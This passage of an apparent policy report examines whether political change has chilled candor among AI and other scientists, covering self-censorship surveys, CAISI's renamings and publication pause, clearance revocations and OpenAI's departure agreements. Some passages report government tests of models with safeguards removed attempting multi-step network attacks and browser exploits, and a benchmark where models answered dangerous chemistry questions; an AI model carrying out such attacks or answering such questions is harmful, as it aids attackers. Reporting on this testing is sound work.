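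The most useful of these surveys comes from SciOPS, Arizona State University's panel of academic scientists. It went to a random sample of the panel, and 280 people at 131 universities responded. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson, two of the researchers, explain in The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* that the survey asked what scientists had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or career. Fifty-five percent had reviewed or adjusted keywords in research proposals, almost half had reframed a topic, 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans for research on at least one topic.

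According to the university's summary, 55% reported "editing" keywords, but the question also counted people who reviewed their keywords and may have left them unchanged. The responses about abandoning topics are therefore stronger evidence. Kempner found that 17% of researchers whom politicians had singled out by name dropped studies afterward. SciOPS found that about twice that share abandoned topics in a sample that nobody had singled out. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a chilling effect that has spread well beyond the people the government punished.

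Bright Line Watch, a research group that studies American democracy, ran a similar survey of 760 political scientists in late April 2025. Nearly two-thirds said they were refraining from some activity, according to Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025). More than half were avoiding public communication such as social media, a third were avoiding some topics in class, and a fifth were avoiding some research topics. Among scholars who were not American citizens, 78% were staying off social media, and many of them worried about their immigration status. This is relevant to AI because many of the field's researchers in the United States hold visas.

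When Bright Line Watch asked scholars why they censored themselves, 64% named harassment, online or in person, 48% named losing a job or promotion, and 26% named legal penalties. A government can take away a grant or a visa, but a new government may also increase the fear of harassment by strangers without doing anything itself, if its supporters feel freer to go after people it has criticised.

In June and July 2025, scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science emailed a survey to their members. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025) analyses 1,392 responses to the 35,166 emails sent. Of the respondents, 48% said that a chilling effect on free speech had affected them. The survey did not define the phrase, so it could cover anything from deleting a word to feeling uneasy at a conference. The Wildlife Society, which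 helped to create the survey, described the same 48% as people who mentioned being silenced, which is a much stronger claim. It also reported that only 2% of respondents supported the administration's changes. It warned that the people hurt most by the changes may have been the most eager to reply, while government employees and immigrants may have been afraid to.

The largest of these surveys asked whether researchers had avoided topics because of state policy but did not ask the same about the federal government, which limits its relevance here. The research organisation Ithaka S+R emailed 225,663 university addresses between September and November 2025 and analysed 4,003 responses. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports that 20% had avoided certain research topics in response to changes in state law or policy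 over the past five years. The figure was 29% in the 21 states that have passed laws or policies restricting what universities may teach on subjects such as race and gender.

The state figures allow a comparison that the federal surveys do not. If 29% avoided topics in the 21 states and 20% did so overall, the share in the other states was below 20%. Researchers in both groups of states lived under the same president in the same months but under different state laws, so the president cannot explain the gap. The two groups may also differ in other ways.

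### Pressure from colleagues and from the left

Most surveys since January 2025 are based on the assumption that the threat to candor comes from the Trump administration. Other evidence shows that many academics were already holding back their views before Trump returned to office, for fear of students and colleagues who were mostly on the left.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, keeps a database of attempts to punish scholars for their speech. These attempts came from students, other academics, administrators, politicians and members of the public, across the political spectrum. FIRE invited 635 scholars from the 2020 to 2024 cases to take a survey, and 209 (33%) completed it. One in five respondents had lost a job. 35% said they were less likely to say similar things again, 35% said they were more likely to, and 29% reported no change.

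The largest group of liberals (43%) had become less likely to repeat such views, while the largest group of conservatives (44%) had become more likely to do so. FIRE suggests that the attacks may do more to discourage liberals from speaking out, but it also allows for a simpler explanation. Conservatives who stay in a mostly liberal profession may already be unusually willing to take criticism, because those who minded it more have left or never joined.

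FIRE also found that 49% of the targeted scholars received at least moderate private support from colleagues at their own institution, but only 34% received it publicly. For conservatives, the figures were 43% and 19%. These gaps are a good example of Kuran's preference falsification.

In a separate FIRE survey of university teachers in 2024, when Biden was president, about one in three said they had toned down their writing to avoid controversy. More than half of the conservatives said they at least occasionally hid their political beliefs from colleagues to protect their careers. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* found that more conservative professors also censored themselves more on contested findings in their field, such as evolved differences between the sexes, with modest correlations of 0.20 to 0.35. Their fears had some basis. According to the review article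 *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada found that between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of doctoral students, would support a campaign to dismiss a scholar who reported controversial findings.

The Martin Center (2025), a North Carolina group that studies higher education and criticises diversity programmes, surveyed American scientists in the first year of Trump's second term. Nearly a quarter worried that they could not speak freely about their own areas of expertise. In its press release, the group presents this finding alongside scientists' complaints about diversity programmes, while SciOPS and the ecologists attribute similar worries to Trump. A scientist who distrusts both Trump and diversity programmes could appear in both sets of figures.

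A change of government can alter who holds back their views as well as how many people do. Someone who doubted the case for AI regulation might have found it harder to say so in a university department in 2023 than at a congressional hearing in 2025. However, the academics in these surveys worked mostly in other fields, so AI researchers may not divide along the same lines.

### What AI researchers say they believe

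Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked what they expect or fear. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. The survey took place during Biden's presidency, when models were far weaker than today's.

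O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for a probability treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take its own survey and kept 4,260 completed responses. The key question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three categories per answer.

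The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while only 3% of respondents named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have given the public a distorted idea of what AI researchers think.

The 3% for existential risk excludes alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%), which were separate categories. Together the five total at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into several categories. Malicious use, the largest category, is one of the two dangers that make up "AI risk" as this report uses the term. So a sizeable minority of researchers gave answers that fall within the work of a government adviser on AI risk, though they rarely used the word "extinction".

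The two surveys are consistent with each other. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about fake videos, because those already exist. Neither answer shows what that researcher would say to a senator.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about the same proportion of company staff and academics mentioned existential risk, as Karanam reports from her work sorting the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* If company staff were afraid of alarming their employers, they might be expected to mention it less. The similarity is only weak evidence of candor, because the heads of several AI companies were themselves talking about extinction in 2024, so an employee who mentioned it was taking little risk. On other subjects, practically none of the company staff named environmental damage, compared with 2% of academics, and company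 staff were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. They may believe these things, or they may have learned not to say the opposite.

Many AI scientists hold mixed views, so they can change their tone without lying. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. An expert with such views could truthfully stress the dangers to Biden's officials and the benefits to Trump's, but each audience would hear only half of the expert's opinion. This is a loss of candor if the expert chose which half to present out of fear, and none of these surveys asked about that choice.

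A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues came close to the subject. It covered 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, most of whom opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The survey also asked what they would do if their own organisation took on such work, including whether they would speak out. Answers to such questions show that people can imagine themselves protesting, but they are a poor guide to how many will do it, since a real protest, unlike a questionnaire answer, might lose them their job.

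None of these surveys measured self-censorship among AI experts both before and after a change of government. The SciOPS sample included computer scientists, but the published summaries do not separate them from chemists and biologists, and the question covers only the period since January 2025. Ithaka's sample contained 73 computer scientists, who were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided a topic because of state law, but that group is too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. The survey evidence used to argue that political change has made AI experts less candid therefore comes from other fields.

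### Who answers, and what they will not admit

Each survey is weaker because most of the people invited to take it did not respond. The table gives usable responses as a share of invitations.

| Survey | Usable responses | Share of invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Kempner, 2006 | 82 | 51% |
| FIRE, targeted scholars | 209 | 33% |
| PIPSC, 2013 | 4,069 | 26% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
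| American Society of Naturalists, 2025 | 1,392 | 4.0% |
| Desikan and Carter, 2022 | 1,828 | 3.9% |
| Ruediger and colleagues, 2025 | 4,003 | 1.8% |

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who reply resemble those who do not. On a subject like fear, the two groups probably differ, and the difference may change with the government. Suppose an agency has 1,000 scientists, of whom 200 hold back their views under every government. Under a friendly government, 4% of scientists reply, whether or not they hold back. The pollster gets 40 responses, 8 of them from people who hold back, and correctly reports 20%. A hostile government then takes over and makes those 200 people angry, so 8% of them reply, while the rest still reply at 4%. The pollster now gets 48 responses, 16 of them from people who hold back, and reports 33%. Self-censorship seems to have risen by two-thirds, although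 the same 200 people are holding back.

If the 200 are frightened instead, and only 2% reply, the pollster reports 11% and concludes that scientists have become braver. Inviting ten times as many people would not help, because it would reproduce the same error with ten times as many responses.

People who reply may still give inaccurate answers. Someone who softened a finding may be ashamed of it, may not consider it self-censorship, or may doubt that the survey is anonymous, as the three researchers who feared a subpoena did. Those who admit it are recalling their motives, and it is easier to remember giving in to intimidation than losing interest in a topic.

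Pollsters can use a list experiment to let people admit something sensitive without revealing who has admitted it. In an invented example, a pollster splits 400 AI researchers at random into two groups of 200. The first group sees four harmless statements about the past year: I reviewed a paper, I travelled abroad for work, I changed jobs, and I gave an interview. Each person reports only how many are true, not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I softened a statement about AI risk because I feared the consequences."

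| Number of true statements | People with four statements | People with five statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 52 |
| 4 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 | (not possible) | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.9** | **2.2** |

Because the groups were assigned at random, both should have done about the same number of harmless things. The extra 0.3 in the second group's average must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% of researchers have softened a statement. If only 12% admit it when asked directly, then roughly 18% of researchers are hiding it.

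The method has flaws. The three people who answered "5" have revealed that the sensitive statement applies to them, and a wary person might answer "4" instead, which would make the estimate too low. To avoid this, pollsters try to choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of one person. Adding a sensitive statement can also change how people count the others. The method also doesn't correct for people who never open the email.

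The larger drawback is imprecision. With 400 people, the margin of error on that 30% is about 20 percentage points either way. A direct question would have a margin of about 3 points, but the answers may be false. To detect a change of 10 points between two governments, a pollster would need roughly 3,000 respondents each time. That rules out a list experiment on the staff of a small agency such as CAISI, or on any other group where the question matters most. A list experiment on the whole field would have been feasible. O'Donovan and colleagues had 4,260 respondents in the summer of 2024, six months before the change of president, and a single list question would have provided the baseline that is now missing.

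## Government AI scientists and former officials

CAISI has too few scientists for a survey to estimate how many of them withhold their views. But its contracts, directors and publications are on record, so one can ask whether each change since Trump's return to office shows censorship, self-censorship or only a change of priorities, which any new government is entitled to make.

### Layoffs that stopped short

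After Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that no other group in government could match the institute's expertise, and that she looked forward to its future work. The passage Meyer quotes contains no criticism of the new administration. Departing directors usually write such things, but someone who wanted to protect the colleagues she was leaving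 would also write them.

Two weeks later Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its staff, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Meyer's request for comment before publication. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier and called for a "light-touch" model based on standards. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with a plan to silence the scientists.

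On 4 March Axios reported that the institute had so far escaped cuts, partly because of objections from Congress. By then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, even though Musk's cost-cutting team had put the institute's future in doubt.

Nobody has reported that an official suppressed a finding during these weeks, so the episode was not censorship. It may have had a chilling effect, but there is no public evidence that anyone toned down a report. The institute did not attend the Paris summit, so its scientists could not present their work to other governments there. Vance's speech at the summit makes a change of priorities the most likely explanation.

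### New words, and work that disappeared

The new priorities reached outside scientists in March 2025 through a new agreement that NIST sent to its research partners, Wired reported. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, EMEA Tribune's reprint of the Wired article, NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The agreement also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and for labelling synthetic content. The new wording reflects Trump's January order, which had called for AI systems free of ideological bias.

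Partners could describe safety work in other words, but rewording could not restore the work on labelling fake images. NIST was setting priorities, and the reported changes did not stop partners from publishing on fairness elsewhere, but they did give partners a reason to censor themselves. Nobody has counted how many university laboratories left fairness out of their proposals to remain partners, but some may have, much as the sex researchers in Kempner's study removed "red flag" words from theirs.

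Britain had just made a similar change without a change of government. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer reports that the institute explicitly dropped societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as the next logical step, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that security had been its focus from the start. Britain had also refused to sign the Paris declaration, so it is plausible that the government wanted to please Washington, though no public document establishes this.

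British institute staff are civil servants, and under the Civil Service Code they may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. They must also keep the confidence of current ministers while remaining able to work equally well for a future government. This protects British scientists from being seen as one party's experts, but it also discourages blunt public warnings, whichever party is in power.

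The American institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a more combative reason from Lutnick, who said that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, still welcomed the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as the same core mission under a new name.

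For a year the group had reason to be pleased, because CAISI kept testing models and NIST did not rush to remove the word "safety" everywhere. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which began with about 200 industry partners, kept its name until May 2026, when it became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected expanded goals, including innovation and adoption.

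The name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording allows work on loss of control but does not encourage it, because that danger is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which is awkward for a scientist whose test results might support regulation.

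The latest change in vocabulary may do more damage than the loss of the word "safety". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. If a government scientist now writes that super intelligence could escape human control, readers cannot tell whether the warning is about such a system or a customer-service chatbot.

### Two directors in three months

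In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he held the job for four days and was reportedly pushed out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

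The department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but the department did not deny that his employer was the reason for its decision.

None of the reports mentions anything Burns had said or written, so his removal was not censorship, or a reprisal in the sense of a penalty for a statement. It probably affects candor in another way. Few people outside the frontier AI companies have tested the strongest models from the inside. If a few years at the wrong company rule someone out, the government loses some of the few people who could tell it most, and researchers who might want a federal job later have a reason to choose their employers by politics.

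Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In May, Fall called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI", and CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with AI companies. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation. A department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

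Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, did not believe this. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked for the justification by 1 September. He also asked why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Fall has given no public explanation that settles the matter.

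### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tested while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. CAISI was to continue evaluating models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

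The Journal's evidence comes from unnamed sources, but if its report is right, this was censorship. The White House did not deny the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

According to the Journal, the directive came amid growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a blanket pause also withholds conclusions that are of little use to an attacker, such as how a model's hacking ability compares with that of last year's models.

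Officials were also competing for control of AI testing. Trump's order gave the new classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Some officials complained that these bodies would repeat CAISI's work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that two advisers who had favoured a light touch, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had left or were leaving, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was gaining influence. So the officials who wanted less published were among those who took the danger most seriously. The public may learn less about AI risk whether officials dismiss it and cut the budget of scientists who study it, or fear it and classify their results.

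The first widely known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. On 26 June Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed with the administration about security threats but argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Budd's approach fits Loury's account, since a Republican who talks about beating China has natural cover that an advocate of AI safety lacks.

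### What came back

Publication resumed on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story, with an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table lists CAISI's evaluations of individual models since Trump's return to office, based on NIST's publication list and the evaluations themselves.

| Model | Developer | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 |
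| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | After testing in November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 |
| *Journal reports the order to stop* | | *9 June 2026* |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 |

A reader of this list would not have noticed a halt without the Journal's sources, because the eleven weeks between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were shorter than an earlier gap. Censorship usually leaves traces, but when a small agency publishes irregularly, the only trace may be a leak.

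All the developers are Chinese. Under Biden, the institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Trump, individual evaluations of American models had disappeared from the list well before June 2026, so the reported order cannot be the cause, and there is no sign of an earlier one. One reason for the change is that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results as appropriate. Another is that CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, whereas anyone can download and test a model whose weights are public. Companies often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026), which they might not do if every result became public.

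The government still publishes some information about American models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model's overall ability to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives more detail. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The two best completed the whole attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

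The headline finding, that a Chinese model lags behind, suits the administration. The same figures are also a frank public warning about American models, although the text doesn't name those models. Reporting on a Chinese rival is a safe way to publish uncomfortable figures about American models, whether or not the scientists planned it. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could make them do.

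CAISI seems to have stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan asked it to check whether these models repeated Communist Party talking points, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* included findings on censorship. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations left this out, and the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only capability, safeguards and security. The change is odd because the administration had asked for this work and the results embarrassed a rival. The Commerce Department has not publicly explained it, and the cause could be a lack of time or an order from above.

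CAISI has kept working on weapons risks. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI, which tests models and supplies training data, released a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. In November CAISI asked for public comment by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

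The government shares much less about its own classified testing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework advocates urged Trump to publish had been final since August. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued. It received 132 pages, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

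### Manuscripts and classified work

Scientists who have handled classified information remain under some restrictions after they leave government. In the United States, people with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit any later writing that touches on it for government review before publication. The duty lasts for life and also covers fiction.

The Supreme Court upheld such agreements in 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the court still ordered him to hand over his earnings. In 2019 five former officials sued, arguing that the review system was so slow and arbitrary that authors censored themselves. An appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021.

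Prepublication review can become political, as it did for the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser. Ellen Knight, a career official, spent months reviewing the book and concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified material. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he concluded that it still did. The Justice Department sued to stop the book but failed because copies were already in circulation. Knight later said through her lawyer that political appointees had taken over the review. The department dropped its case against Bolton in June 2021, five months after Biden took office.

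Few AI scientists have had to worry about such reviews, because CAISI's evaluations are unclassified by mandate. That may change, since CAISI's 2026 agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings and Trump's June order made the most important hacking tests classified. The scientists who run those tests will know more about the danger than almost anyone outside the companies. Even decades later, some will need permission from whichever government is in office to write about it.

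### The Krebs order

Former officials without a manuscript to publish can still lose their security clearance, which lets them see classified information. Many keep theirs after leaving because employers pay for it. In March 2025 Trump withdrew access from a group of former officials, including Joe Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who had helped to shape AI policy. Sullivan could expect to find work without a clearance, but losing one might end the career of a consultant to defence companies.

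A month later, on 9 April 2025, Trump signed a memorandum revoking the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in Trump's first term. Trump had dismissed him in November 2020 after he vouched for the security of that year's presidential election. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of other people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that uses AI to detect attacks, where he was an executive. Trump also ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government.

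The memorandum called Krebs a "significant bad-faith actor" who had used his agency to suppress conservative views on social media, and it accused him of falsely denying that the 2020 election was rigged. The first charge refers to a real dispute about the agency's contacts with social media companies over misinformation. The second makes the memorandum plainly a reprisal, because it punished Krebs for a statement within his expertise more than four years after he made it.

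SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate. Its shares fell, and within a week Krebs resigned, telling colleagues that he needed to fight this outside the company. Reuters asked 33 large companies and three industry groups to comment on the order against SentinelOne. Only the Cyber Threat Alliance, headed by President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, did so. The others' silence is contemporaneous evidence of a chilling effect, though companies often decline to comment on a competitor's troubles, and some might have stayed silent under any president. Later that month, though, dozens of individual cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter supporting Krebs from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

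Krebs is not an AI scientist, but the order is a warning to any former official with an employer. In the professor's calculation, the penalty fell on the person who spoke, who also gained something from speaking. The order also penalized Krebs's colleagues, who gained nothing. Employers that have seen this will ask about candidates' past statements before hiring them, and experts who are ready to risk their own careers may hesitate to risk other people's.

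### Lobbying limits and new jobs

Federal law also restricts whom former officials may lobby. They may never represent someone else before the executive branch on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on anyone's behalf for one year, and the most senior may not do so for two years. The law does not stop former officials from writing articles or speaking to journalists, and it largely leaves them free to approach Congress. It also exempts communications that only supply scientific or technological information, if the agency has accepted a procedure for them. The law therefore barely affects a former CAISI scientist who wants to warn the public about a model, but it does affect one who wants to lobby the Commerce Department on behalf of an AI company.

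A former official's new employer usually matters more to their candor. Kelly went from the AI Safety Institute to Anthropic, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. They kept access to the strongest models, which most former officials lose. But their employer now approves their public statements, and its political troubles become theirs. Listeners who share Vance's suspicion of large AI companies will also discount what they say now and see such moves as a reason to doubt what they said as officials.

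### Who speaks up after leaving

Some officials become more outspoken after leaving government. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. The Biden White House had rarely put a date on such systems in public. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, defended the AI safety staff in February 2025 by appealing to the new government's interests. He told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would be "best served" by keeping the technical, nonpartisan staff who could carry it out.

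Criticism of an administration is better evidence when it comes from the administration's own side, because parties expect their members to criticize rivals. Dean Ball helped write the AI Action Plan as an adviser in Trump's White House and suspended his newsletter on AI policy while he worked there. He left in August 2025 and started writing again. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February 2026, Ball called it "attempted corporate murder". He could not have written that as a serving official and kept his job. By Loury's reasoning, it also carried more weight than the same words from a Democrat, because nobody could attribute it to dislike of Trump's AI policy.

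In October 2025, Susan Rice, Biden's former domestic policy adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Neither is an AI expert, but their signatures made it harder to treat the warning as partisan.

These examples overrepresent people with a platform. Journalists can't quote officials who leave and keep quiet, so nobody knows how many there are. Leaving can also give someone more influence without making them more candid. Sacks left the White House in early 2026 for a presidential advisory council, and his reported calls before the May postponement were private.

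## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Employees of frontier AI companies usually see a new model months before government scientists do. They also sign contracts that limit what they may say, and some of these limits last long after the job ends.

### What each contract forbids

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids employees to disclose their employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the employer, even if they only cite public facts or give an opinion. The employment lawyer Christine Shen (2024), in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, writes that non-disparagement clauses have for years been standard when staff leave.

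Two invented sentences show how confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements differ. "The model we will release in March is twice the size of the last one" breaks a confidentiality agreement because the size is secret, but it doesn't break a non-disparagement agreement because it contains no criticism. "The company published its last safety report three weeks late, which I think was careless" breaks only a non-disparagement agreement, because the publication date is public.

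Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements both forbid the kind of statement a congressional committee would most want to hear, such as "Our unreleased model broke into another company's network during a test, and managers ignored it." Truth is a defence against a libel suit in the United States, but it does not excuse breaking a promise not to criticise.

### OpenAI's departure papers

In May 2024 several senior people left OpenAI, and outsiders wondered why none of them would explain their departures. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passage. Five days later Piper explained how OpenAI got people to sign, in a second article based on hundreds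 of pages of leaked documents.

OpenAI paid its staff largely in share-like units, which vested (became the employee's own) over time. Under the company's terms, anyone who left had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep units that had already vested. Such a release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes. The document OpenAI gave departing staff also barred them from criticizing the company or disclosing the document's terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the wording, which required employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and made them liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke the agreement.

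In two cases Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

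One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell their units only when it arranged a sale, so his units would have been worth a great deal on paper but he could never have sold them. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity, as Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on 18 May.

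The secrecy clause restricted the employee and also misled the public, because a former researcher's silence looked like satisfaction. Without the clause, a journalist who asked for the researcher's opinion could have learned that a contract prevented an answer.

### Why most people signed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a departing employee's units are worth 100 and that there is a 20% chance the employee will later want to make a criticism worth 30 to them. The freedom to criticise is then worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so refusing to sign makes sense only if the employee thinks there is less than a 6% chance that the company will cancel the units. Few people would be that confident after the company had sent them an email threatening their equity. But if 500 people leave and all of them sign, about 100 will later want to make a criticism that they have promised not to make.

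Piper reported that most former employees gave in, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, did not. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If both figures are right, he was prepared to let the family's net worth fall from about $2.35 million to about $350,000.

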